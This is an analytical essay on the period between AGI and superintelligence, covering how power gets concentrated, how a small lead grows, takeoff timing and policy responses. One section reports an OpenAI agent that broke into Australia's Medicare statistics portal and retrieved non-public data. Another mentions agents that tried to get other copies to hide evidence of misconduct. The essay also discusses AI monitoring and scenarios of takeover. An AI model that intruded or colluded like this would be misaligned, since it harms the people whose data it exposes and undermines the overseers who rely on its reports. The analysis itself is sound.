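Trammell and Ho compare ways of sharing wealth by how much control they give citizens over the capital that produces it. A universal basic income gives them very little, since they receive money and can only influence companies by voting for politicians who regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund also lets the state act as a shareholder, even in companies that move abroad. Universal basic capital gives each citizen shares, along with the dividends and perhaps the votes. The option that gives citizens the most control is deliberately extreme, and adds devices that let them shut down some of the machines. These devices would replace the strike by letting people withhold their capital when they can no longer withhold their labour, but would also make sabotage and blackmail much easier.

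Owning shares gives people a say only if their stake is large enough. In the invented example, the poorer half could receive its 0.1% of output as dividends on ordinary shares instead of as cash. It would be just as comfortable but have roughly 0.1% of the shareholder votes. To have real influence, it would need a far larger stake or special rights, such as a veto over certain decisions. Ownership won't spread that widely by itself. Trammell notes that 42% of Americans owned no stocks in 2022, and that stocks are distributed much more unequally than income. Laws or early agreements to share the gains from AI could spread ownership more widely.

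### How many value systems should hold power?

Even if everyone were comfortable, people could object that it is unfair for a small group to make all the important decisions. Another argument is that the number of value systems among the powerful affects how good the future is, regardless of who benefits from it.

Suppose most people care little about distant galaxies, but one person in 10,000 would devote them to something valuable and another one in 10,000 would use them for something worthless. Whichever of these people hold power would divide the galaxies equally among themselves. If 20 people chosen at random hold power, the group will probably include neither kind, and on average only about 0.2% of the galaxies will go to the valuable purpose. With 1,000 people the average is about 9%, and with 30,000 it is nearly 50%, after which adding more people barely raises it.

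A larger group can also make bargains that a small one can't. Suppose each member values a unit spent on a shared project, such as preserving Earth's wildlife, a thousandth as much as a unit spent on their own projects. Nobody would fund the shared project alone. But if 5,000 members agreed to contribute one unit each, every member would get a result worth five units to them. With 20 members, the result would be worth only 0.02 units to each, so they would not make the deal. Members who disagree may also correct one another's mistakes, while a lone ruler is likely to be surrounded by flatterers, both human and artificial.

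Diversity also has drawbacks, because more value systems mean more possible conflicts, slower decisions and a greater chance of including someone dangerous. If one person in a million would destroy everything and nobody could stop them, the average in the example would fall from nearly 50% with 30,000 people to 18% with a million. That result depends heavily on nobody being able to stop them, but a large group could watch its members or require everyone's consent before anyone used the most dangerous technologies.

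The calculation also assumes that some purposes really are better than others, which some philosophers deny, and its rates are guesses. Its least realistic assumption is probably that the powerful are a random sample of humanity. People who seize power together tend to know and resemble one another. Twenty executives and officials from one country might hold only three or four views among them of what the future is for, so adding another twenty from the same offices would help much less than the calculation predicts.

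## Why might the period between AGI and superintelligence be the most dangerous?

Decisions that governments and companies make before a superintelligence exists will largely determine how many people share control of it, and under what rules. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* (2025), the policy analyst Anton Leicht expects them to make those decisions in terrible conditions.

Leicht argues that small differences in policy could lead to very different futures. States can influence the outcome because training a leading model takes too many chips and too much electricity to hide easily. A government could decide whether anyone builds superintelligence, whether the builder is a company or a state agency, and what safety standards it must meet. Leicht doubts that governments can choose well today, since they know too little about the technology and few voters care. Once AGI is in wide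 use, governments will know more and voters will care a great deal. Politicians will then consider drastic measures they would dismiss today, some of which could be disastrous.

By then, AGI may also have disrupted the politics that produces such measures. Many office workers could lose their jobs at once. They live in every region and include many wealthy and politically active people, so politicians might rush to crack down on AI or introduce benefits the state can't afford. Relations between states could worsen too. A country that depends on selling remote office work could lose its main export, and one that feared a rival's AI might attack before the rival grew stronger. Meanwhile, legislators who barely understand AGI would be applying laws written for a different technology.

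Leicht therefore recommends improving the conditions in which people will later write laws for superintelligence, rather than drafting detailed ones now. Researchers could study the effects of AI on jobs and bring political parties and unions into the discussion before positions become fixed. Governments could give more countries access to advanced AI, so that fewer feel threatened by it. They could also reform slow agencies and hire people who follow the technology closely.

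### Signs of disruption in 2026

American labour figures support part of this. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports two research groups' calculation that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would predict, a shortfall of about 4.5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the shortfall comes from workers who were never hired, not from layoffs. The entry-level share of job postings was 3–8% lower than usual in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed across the whole economy.

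The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the gap. AI is especially unlikely to explain the early part of the decline, because in 2023 it could do far less office work than it can now.

The unemployment rate fell to 4.0% in November, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, and one economist described the labour market as at or very near full employment. But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and the labour force shrank by a million over the year. People who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, so the rate can fall while fewer people have jobs. These figures are far from the mass displacement Leicht describes, but they don't disprove his prediction, which was about what would happen once AI could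 replace office workers outright.

Politicians have reacted before any such displacement. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that RAISE US, one of the groups behind the jobs calculation, started with more than $500 million to help workers move into new careers. Its co-founder Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, warned of unemployment high enough to destabilise American democracy. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, an interview with Leicht, the host describes protests across the country against data centres. Leicht now thinks even a little unemployment due to AI could upend national politics, especially if AI agents replace junior staff and cut off the route to senior jobs. The protests fit his fears, but RAISE US, founded by a Democrat and a Republican, is doing roughly what he recommended.

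Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs how the Australian government learned of an AI agent's misconduct, using emails and text messages released to the country's parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed the responsible agency at an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff noticed the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

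The whole delay lasted about 92 days, and the government accounted for roughly a tenth of it. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, but the prime minister complained that the company had taken "way too long". A duty to report within days could have removed most of the month between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but not the eight weeks before that, when OpenAI itself may not have known. The government has set up a taskforce and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. That is fast for a parliament, but the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents could finish alone doubled in the seven months to October.

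A government that acts faster won't necessarily act more wisely. In May, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* discussed White House plans to test the most advanced models for safety. Critics feared that the administration would use any licensing scheme to block models whose politics it disliked, or to press companies for favours. So the same measure could be either prudent or harmful in Leicht's terms, depending on who runs it.

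There is less evidence about relations between states, and much of it consists of forecasts. In May, Leicht predicted in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, that access to the best AI would soon be scarce and selective. The Medicare breach shows a milder kind of dependence, since Australia had to learn from a foreign company what had happened on its own servers. Sharing access more widely would reduce such dependence, but Leicht has come to stress the risk of doing so. In *Locked Down*, he says it is only a matter of time before people with bad intentions obtain models as dangerous as those now inside the leading companies.

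### How long would the period last?

Leicht's argument depends on a substantial gap between the widespread use of AGI and the arrival of superintelligence. He expects the gap to last years, because businesses will adopt AGI slowly and further progress may require new chip factories and new ideas. He accepts that the argument doesn't apply to a rapid intelligence explosion.

Scott Alexander estimates the odds of both parts of this assumption in *My AI Opinions* (2026). He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that AI clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields follows within a year, a 50% chance within four years, and a 75% chance within ten. He thinks AGI would take longer to spread through the economy, with a 50% chance that it does at least half of knowledge work within ten years of its invention.

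If Alexander is right, superhuman AI will probably arrive while most offices are still adapting to AGI. Mass unemployment might then come too late to affect the most important decisions, which would weaken the part of Leicht's case that depends on labour politics. But voters would also have less time to notice what was happening, and officials less time to learn from mistakes. Alexander gave his odds in June, before other forecasters brought their dates forward in response to November's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic.

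If takeoff lasted a few months, governments would have almost no time to make new policy. A legislature might hold one round of hearings. People would have to rely almost entirely on the laws, treaties and office-holders they already had, so any preparation would need to happen before AGI.

### Which problems can wait for superintelligence?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, makes a separate case for early action that holds even if takeoff is fast. It imagines the technological and political changes of 1925–2025 squeezed into ten years. The first atomic bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite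 different and much riskier.

If technology advanced ten times faster, people would still think at the same speed. For them, a century of progress in a decade would be like living through the full hundred years while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use "grand challenges" to mean developments that could greatly affect the value of present and future life, depending on how people handle them. Some involve weapons. They estimate that a large aircraft hangar could hold a deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth. Other challenges involve new kinds of politics. If AI systems deserved the vote and each copy got a vote, the systems that copied themselves fastest would soon win every election. The challenges also include opportunities that people could waste, such as using AI to improve public debate.

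MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some of this work can wait, though a sceptic could argue that all of it can, because an aligned superintelligence would deal with it. There is little point in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon search thousands of times faster. Sometimes the best early step is to postpone a decision. For instance, countries could agree that nobody may send probes to settle other star systems yet, which would give people time to consult superintelligence about who should own those systems.

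But we can't leave a problem for superintelligence to solve if the problem arrives first. A president or a chief executive might use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country. A later superintelligence could perhaps work out how to restore democracy, but it would belong to the person who had seized power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before the danger of AI systems seizing power for themselves, because it is easier for AI to help people who are already powerful.

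Other problems may come later, while the chance to deal with them disappears earlier:

- **Closing windows.** AI researchers could refuse as a group to work for any company or government that crossed certain lines. This threat would lose most of its force once AI could do their research. Similarly, rivals have more reason to agree to share power while nobody knows who will win.
- **Precedents.** In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to make major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant agreement has lasted almost 60 years with hardly any changes.
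- **Time lags.** Politicians and chief executives usually stay in office for years, and finding a replacement can take many months. Whoever is in charge when a short takeoff begins will probably still be in charge when it ends.
- **The arrival of help.** As of early 2025, British and American civil servants doing sensitive work couldn't easily use the most powerful models available to the public. If governments sort out security and procurement rules now, officials could get good advice months earlier, which could be a large part of a short takeoff.
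- **Access to help.** Superintelligent advice might go only to the heads of a few companies or to a much wider public. If only a small group had it, other people would find it hard to hold that group to account.

The strongest reason to act early is that someone could seize power, and a successful seizure could remove every later chance to correct it. The argument that early agreements set lasting precedents is weaker, because a bad agreement can last 60 years as easily as a good one.

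### The case against acting early

That weakness is part of a broader objection that early policy will be badly informed. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that someone in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the century's main challenges, even with great effort. Leicht thinks much current work on policy for superintelligence is bound to miss the point. Dean Ball, a former White House official who helped write President Trump's AI Action Plan, raises a concern about democracy. He told Wiblin in an interview that democratic governments are meant to react, with the public moving first. If a small group of experts settles the rules in advance, it may pre-empt voters as well as protect them.

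The objection applies much more to measures that require detailed foresight. Lawmakers could not divide up the asteroids fairly without knowing who can reach them, what they are worth and perhaps whether AI systems can own property. But they need very little foresight to require companies to report serious incidents within a week, or to ban interstellar probes temporarily, provided that a later generation can lift the ban. Leicht has little reason to disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse about measures like these.

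They could also combine their approaches by deciding in advance when to act and working out the details later. Leicht worries that officials will receive so many warnings that they can't tell which ones matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a clear trigger, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. AI could reach that point soon, since Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research by the company's own estimate. An outside body would need to measure this, and setting one up is slow, so that work has to start early.

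### Could AGI help institutions keep up?

AGI could also make governments more capable. It could draft bills, forecast the effects of a tax and explain a new technology to a legislator. Even early systems could sometimes improve people's reasoning. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, a model from 2023, lowered people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months.

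Politicians would still have to want good advice, and they often choose advisers for their loyalty even though they can already consult impartial experts. Some institutions also adopt AI faster than others. Boaz Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, observes that American courts and legislators have been much slower to adapt to AI than the executive branch they are supposed to check. If a ministry can issue a thousand well-argued orders in a week and a court can still review only ten, AI has made the government as a whole more capable but less accountable.

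Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wants to give courts, legislators and the press powerful AI of their own. If an agency tried to bury an AI monitor in documents, the monitor could read them all. Officials could also let it see more secrets than any human inspector, because they could erase its memory afterwards. This could remove much of the oversight bodies' disadvantage if they got the systems early enough. But the executive often controls the secrets, and perhaps the computers the monitor would run on, so the law would have to guarantee access before anyone needed it.

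### A disaster without a single cause

Barak's July 2026 essay also considers how the transition to AGI might go wrong. He gives no numerical odds but thinks it is more likely than not to go well. He discusses catastrophic misuse, loss of control over AI, a seizure of power by a few people and a shift of power towards authoritarian countries. But he guesses that any disaster would be a "hot mess", in which several lesser problems combine.

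In his example, people blame AI for job losses, and their opposition slows data centre construction. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in a serious attack, and the US government panics and withholds all new models from the public. The best systems keep improving in secret, inside companies and national security agencies. China responds with its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a brief advantage and is tempted to strike first. Each step is a fairly natural response to the one before. An earlier forum essay, *Catastrophe through Chaos*, similarly describes people making plausible decisions under pressure until something irreversible happens.

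This supports Leicht's view that ordinary political problems could decide how superintelligence turns out, but it is weak evidence about probabilities. Barak says he isn't a superforecaster, and he defines the hot mess so broadly that it covers most combinations of the other dangers, which makes it easy to pick as the most likely. A commenter on *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* considers deliberate deception by misaligned AI much more likely. Barak replies that today's models don't generally conspire with one another, so people can use many copies to monitor one. Another commenter points out that agents at OpenAI have already tried to get other copies to hide evidence of misconduct. Barak is reassured that monitors caught them.

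Alexander is gloomier than Barak about a future in which AI doesn't wipe people out. He sees a 30% chance that something would still permanently limit humanity's potential, whether partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values or a war on the way to superintelligence. He doesn't divide the 30% among these causes, so we can't tell from his estimate how much of the danger would remain if alignment succeeded.

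### Should the period be shorter or longer?

A shorter period between AGI and superintelligence would leave less time for a coup, a war or a law passed in panic, and would bring superintelligent help sooner. But it would also force people to make the same decisions faster.

An invented example shows how these effects compete. Suppose rushed decisions create a 20% risk of disaster if the period lasts one year, and this risk halves each time the period doubles in length. Suppose also that ongoing dangers, such as an attempted coup, add one percentage point of risk a year.

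| Length of period | Risk from rushed decisions | Risk from standing dangers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | 1% | 21% |
| 4 years | 5% | 4% | 9% |
| 10 years | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| 20 years | 1% | 20% | 21% |

The safest length for this period is about four and a half years. If stronger institutions cut the standing dangers to a quarter of a percentage point a year, the safest length rises to about nine years and the total risk falls by half. Leicht's advice would therefore make each year safer and extra time more valuable.

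No one knows how long takeoff will last, but the case for lengthening it is strong if it would otherwise take a few months, because even a modest delay would greatly increase the time available for decisions. The case for stretching ten years into twenty is much weaker. Extra time helps only if people use it. Barak notes that governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change, and he fears that their response to AI may be more like their response to climate change. Any plan for delay therefore needs to include what governments will do with the time.

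MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest lengthening the period by starting it earlier. If companies found more of the possible software improvements now, AI would have fewer left to exploit all at once later, so the fastest phase would be less extreme. But AGI would also arrive sooner, leaving less time for the preparations that they and Leicht recommend. That looks like a bad trade now that AI is already speeding up research at the leading companies.

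Rushing towards superintelligence would also favour whoever was ahead. Rivals, courts and voters would have less time to respond, and the leader's advantage might become permanent before they could.

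## How does a small lead become a large one?

A leader can pull far ahead during takeoff even if its rival never falls further behind in time. Suppose two companies' AI improves along the same path, with one company always three months behind the other. If AI doubles in capability once a year, three months is a quarter of a doubling, and the leader's system is about 1.19 times as capable as its rival's. If AI doubles every month, three months is three doublings, and the leader's system is eight times as capable.

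### The arithmetic of a lead

If capability doubles every *d* months and the follower lags by *L* months, the leader has completed *L*/*d* more doublings. It is therefore ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*).

| Doubling time | Advantage with a three-month lag | Advantage with a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.19 | 1.41 |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 2 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 |

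If the time lag and the doubling time both stay the same, the leader stays ahead by the same factor, but that factor grows if AI improvement speeds up. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, puts the recent doubling time for AI software at about six months and cites an estimate that automating AI research could cut it to one or two. A three-month lag would then put the leader ahead by a factor of between 2.8 and 8, up from 1.4.

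In an intelligence explosion, the doubling time might keep falling. The simplest case is a system that improves twice as fast whenever it becomes twice as capable, so that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the second takes three months and the third six weeks, and infinitely many doublings would fit into a single year. Capability at time *t* is then proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *T* is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. The follower is where the leader was *L* months ago, so its capability is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t* + *L*). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the leader's advantage:

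1 + *L*/(*T* − *t*)

A three-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 1.25 one year before *T*. The factor rises to 2 at three months before *T*, 4 at one month and about 31 at three days, and it keeps growing without limit as *T* approaches.

No real quantity grows to infinity, so the formula can only describe part of a takeoff. When the leader nears some limit and slows down, the follower reaches the same level three months later and the advantage disappears. How much an enormous ratio matters therefore depends on what the leader can do in a few months.

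"Capability" here has to mean something that can double indefinitely, which rules out most test scores. Researchers often use effective compute, the amount of computing power needed to get the same results with older software. Eight times as much effective compute doesn't make a system eight times as clever. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a Forethought paper, cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold gain might bring 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. A millionfold gain is about 20 doublings, while an eightfold lead is only three. For a three-month lag to equal 20 doublings, capability would have to double every four or five days.

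The formulas also assume that both companies have the same chips and staff, and they leave out trade, spying and any decision by the leader to slow down for safety. Their most important assumption is that the lag stays the same while everything else speeds up.

### A company a few months ahead

In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, applies this reasoning to today's AI companies. She observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. She sees a good chance that a company with a few months' lead around the time AI matches human researchers would quickly develop superhuman AI vastly more powerful than its competitors' AI.

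Cotra worries most that everyone else would come to depend on that company. She expects people to need AI to find security holes, detect fraud and stop hostile drones, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. This works while the defenders' AI is roughly as good as the attackers'. If one company's system were far better than the rest, nothing else could protect people from it. The police and the army would have to rely on the company, and if it had trained the system to obey its chief executive, the government might as well be full of foreign agents. The company could also keep the system to itself and develop weapons that threatened the US military. Cotra would like the law to require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company.

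As she says, a lot depends on the speed of takeoff. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a roughly 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. If ten years of progress were spread evenly over one year, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the recent pace. With three years of progress, it would equal nine months, which would be a large commercial advantage but wouldn't obviously make every rival's AI useless for defence. Cotra's scenario therefore seems to need either a takeoff near the fast end of these guesses or a lead of more than three months. The guesses are loose, and the paper calls its model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

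One reader of Cotra's essay thinks the government is more likely to take over the AI companies, partly or completely, before any of them can overpower it. If that happened, the same arithmetic would apply to whoever controlled the government.

### Does the lag stay the same?

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) once argued that a leader could gain such an advantage even in a fairly gradual takeoff. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress were like that of the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, as he imagined, a lead of somewhere between four months and three years should be enough.

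Leads of that length are common in technology. Kokotajlo thought a secretive project could keep one, because leaks and spying depend on people, who would not get 10 or 100 times faster. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still did not have a bomb until four years after the United States. Given a takeoff of this kind, he put the chance that some project could take over the world at 30% or more.

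He withdrew the argument in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused the number of ideas only the leader has with the time a follower needs to catch up. If the leader has 100 secret ideas and the follower finds 100 ideas a year, the leader is a year ahead. If everyone then works ten times faster, the same 100 ideas put the leader only about five weeks ahead, and the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

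Whether it can find them depends on where its progress comes from. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars speeding up as they join a motorway. If each relies on its own engine, a car that set off three seconds earlier stays three seconds ahead, while the distance between them grows. If a strong wind instead supplies 90% of the acceleration and pushes both cars equally, the distance grows only a little and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. The wind stands for progress that everyone can use, such as published research.

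If the lag shrinks as fast as the doubling time, *L*/*d* stays constant and the leader's advantage doesn't grow. A three-month lag when AI doubles every year and a one-week lag when it doubles every month both put the leader ahead by a factor of about 1.2.

The size of the eventual lead depends on how much of the progress stays with the leader. If AI systems inside one company make most of the discoveries, using computers the company already has, the lag could stay fixed. If takeoff also requires better chips, robots and factories, firms in many countries will contribute and many of the gains will spread. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, similarly expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, and an explosion that involves the whole supply chain to spread it more widely.

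Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. But he disagreed with a reader who suggested that the mistake hardly mattered. He wrote that the more projects a takeoff involves, the more strongly this effect works against any one of them pulling ahead.

### How followers catch up

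*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, asks whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up by using it more efficiently. Copying helps. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other companies had similar models within months. Followers can also train on the answers of a leader's model, which might cut the computing power they need several-fold. Epoch AI doubts that all this makes up for a tenfold disadvantage, partly because leaders copy followers too.

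Copying a leader's method also takes time, and better ideas can't easily shorten the delay. Epoch AI points out that a follower who understood a new method the day it was released might still need three months to train a model with it. If the leader's AI doubles in capability once a year, the leader gains little in those three months. If it doubles every month, the leader's AI is eight times as capable by the time the copy is ready.

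Followers can get more direct help from any model the leader sells. Suppose a company uses its seventh model to build its eighth, then sells access to the eighth. A rival can use that model to build a ninth without paying to develop the seventh or eighth, and might even overtake the leader. The leader could avoid this by keeping its best model for its own research and selling a weaker one. But it would lose revenue that could have bought more chips, and a rival that kept selling its best model might outspend it. The leader can more easily forgo that revenue for a few months than for several years, so withholding the best model works best in a short takeoff.

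Theft is the quickest way to catch up. A model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned, and anyone who copies them has the model. Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, warns that China could steal an automated AI researcher and start its own intelligence explosion. China might even move faster than the United States if it took fewer precautions.

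Anyone who stole an AI model would still need chips to run it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If China stole a US model but could run only a seventh as many copies, it would draw level on the day of the theft but probably begin to fall behind again the next day, and it would have to keep stealing models to stay close.

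### How large are the gaps now?

Most measurements compare closed models, which companies run on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

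Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. Over the next 29 days, the gap grew by 29 days, because a gap measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. A single figure can therefore depend more on release dates than on the developers.

The gap also varies by ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the October estimate for hacking and related skills. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put that gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model for tests they have seen, so public scores may understate the gap.

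The leading companies are closer to one another. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports October scores on one widely used index of 58 for Anthropic's best model, 55 for Moonshot's and 53 each for OpenAI's and Google's. These scores support Cotra's premise about released models. But Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. During a takeoff, their unreleased models would matter most.

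If shared progress were as powerful as Kokotajlo's wind, lags should shrink as AI research speeds up. The evidence so far is mixed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026, so the general gap hasn't shrunk. But AISI's figures show the cyber gap narrowing. The recent acceleration at Anthropic is too new and uncertain for this to be a good test yet.

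All these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 contrasts this backward-looking gap with the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two can differ greatly once one developer speeds up. Suppose the follower is now where the leader was three months ago, and the leader has doubled its capability every month since. The follower is three months behind by the backward-looking measure, but if it doubles only once a year, it will need three years to reach the leader's present level.

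### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A lead in AI might also become a lead in wealth. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers economies in which output pays for AI and robots that produce still more output. Growth keeps accelerating, and under the formula output becomes infinite at a finite date, which comes sooner for a larger economy. If two isolated countries start with outputs of 100 and 80, and their dates are 40 and 50 years away, their outputs are 400 and 200 after 30 years. After 38 years they are 2,000 and about 333.

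Trade between countries makes it much harder for a leading country to outgrow the rest of the world. A country with a quarter of world output can't outgrow the other three quarters if they trade with one another, because together they are the larger economy. It would need more than half of world output, either alone or with allies. Forethought thinks the United States could plausibly exceed half alone if it led on AI, and notes that the United States and its allies together already do.

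The spread of technology is a bigger obstacle. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by, for example, showing German manufacturers how to build better robots. Germany could then use those robots to build more. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid many profitable sales. Forethought thinks it might do so to exclude authoritarian countries, as it already does with advanced chips, or because a small group had seized power and wanted dominance more than prosperity. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so a country with a head start of years, or perhaps only months, might stay ahead without much effort.

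A single company would find it harder to outgrow the rest of the world. In Forethought's example, the company has nine months before a rival matches its AI, and must turn $1 trillion of machines and buildings into more than the $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. That is possible if its capital doubles every month, since nine doublings make $512 trillion. If its capital doubles once a year, as Forethought first estimated for the period just after AGI, it ends up with only $1.7 trillion. Forethought later judged success more plausible, because a company in this position would probably already have had a software explosion, which would give it AI much better than AGI.

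Sytsma simulated competition between two blocs under thousands of assumptions. The gap between them eventually closed in only about a fifth of the runs, whether the leader's head start lasted three months or two years. A longer head start mainly made the outcome more extreme. When investment could adjust quickly, the leader became 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% with a two-year one. In almost all of these runs, the leader's better technology helped it improve its technology faster. Even then, reaching a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average.

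Sytsma drew the strength of that feedback evenly from a range in which five eighths of the values make a technological lead grow by itself. That choice produced much of the divergence, so these percentages are not probabilities. The comparison between head starts is more informative, and it suggests that being six months or a year behind matters less to a follower than whether the leader's gains spread to others faster than they compound.

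### From capability to military dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness compares a lead in superintelligence to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had dug in, but the American-led coalition had weapons about 20 to 30 years more advanced. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because billions of artificial scientists might make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He thinks a lead of a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion were very fast.

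The comparison shows what better weapons can do once an army has them. The coalition had already designed, tested and bought its weapons and trained people to use them. It then spent more than five months moving its forces to the Gulf and over five weeks bombing Iraq before the ground war. A country with better AI might at first have only better designs. It would have to test them, build factories and equip its forces before its rival caught up. A chip factory currently takes two and a half to six and a half years to build, according to Sytsma. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to multiply rapidly, but admits that unknown limits and frictions could slow things down. If they did, a three-month lead in software would end long before the country could build a new army.

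Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent too, by finding submarines, sabotaging missiles with tiny drones and shooting down any missiles that were launched. But the attack would have to work almost perfectly the first time. If a rival had 500 warheads and the attack stopped 99% of them, five would remain, enough to destroy several large cities. The attacker could never rehearse against the rival's real submarines, so even a leader with a decisive advantage might not be sure of it.

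Hacking is the most likely exception, since it needs no new factories. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used such a lead. In the spring, the company limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and let trusted defenders use it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. About five months later, a Chinese open-weight model had similar abilities. A less scrupulous company could have spent those five months attacking instead. But breaking into a rival's computers would not necessarily disarm it, since the rival might repair them or retaliate by other means.

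A company might be able to take control of its own government with a lead much too small to defeat an army. In his review, Kokotajlo says he imagined a company taking over the government from within, through lobbying and activism made far more effective by AI, and "maybe some skullduggery". He says he had never imagined it fighting a war against the United States.

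## Would several superintelligences keep one another in check?

If followers catch up quickly, there might be no company or state with a decisive strategic advantage. Several superintelligences would then exist at once, each obeying a different government or company. At first these might be the American and Chinese governments and a few companies, with some smaller states following later. None could simply impose its will on the rest. How long that lasted would depend on what each could gain by attacking.

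### The proliferation argument

A pessimistic argument, common on AI safety forums, assumes that alignment succeeds. Developers will probably build the first AGIs to follow instructions, because they want to stay in charge and can correct such a system when it goes wrong. Whoever has the first AGI could try to stop anyone else from building one. But this would mean sabotaging rival projects and watching the whole world for new ones, at some risk of nuclear war, and most leaders would probably be unwilling to do it. AGI that can improve itself would then spread from two or three owners to ten, and later to a hundred.

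Sooner or later, one owner tells an AI to hide, improve itself and prepare an attack. The AI might build robot factories underground or in space, where rivals can't inspect them, and design a weapon nobody has prepared for. If the first to strike wins, even a peaceful owner has a reason to strike before somebody else does. Each new owner is also another person who might be cruel, frightened or careless. On this view, a handful of systems controlled by governments might coexist for a while, as the nine nuclear-armed states have, but not indefinitely unless they found ways of cooperating that no human has thought of.

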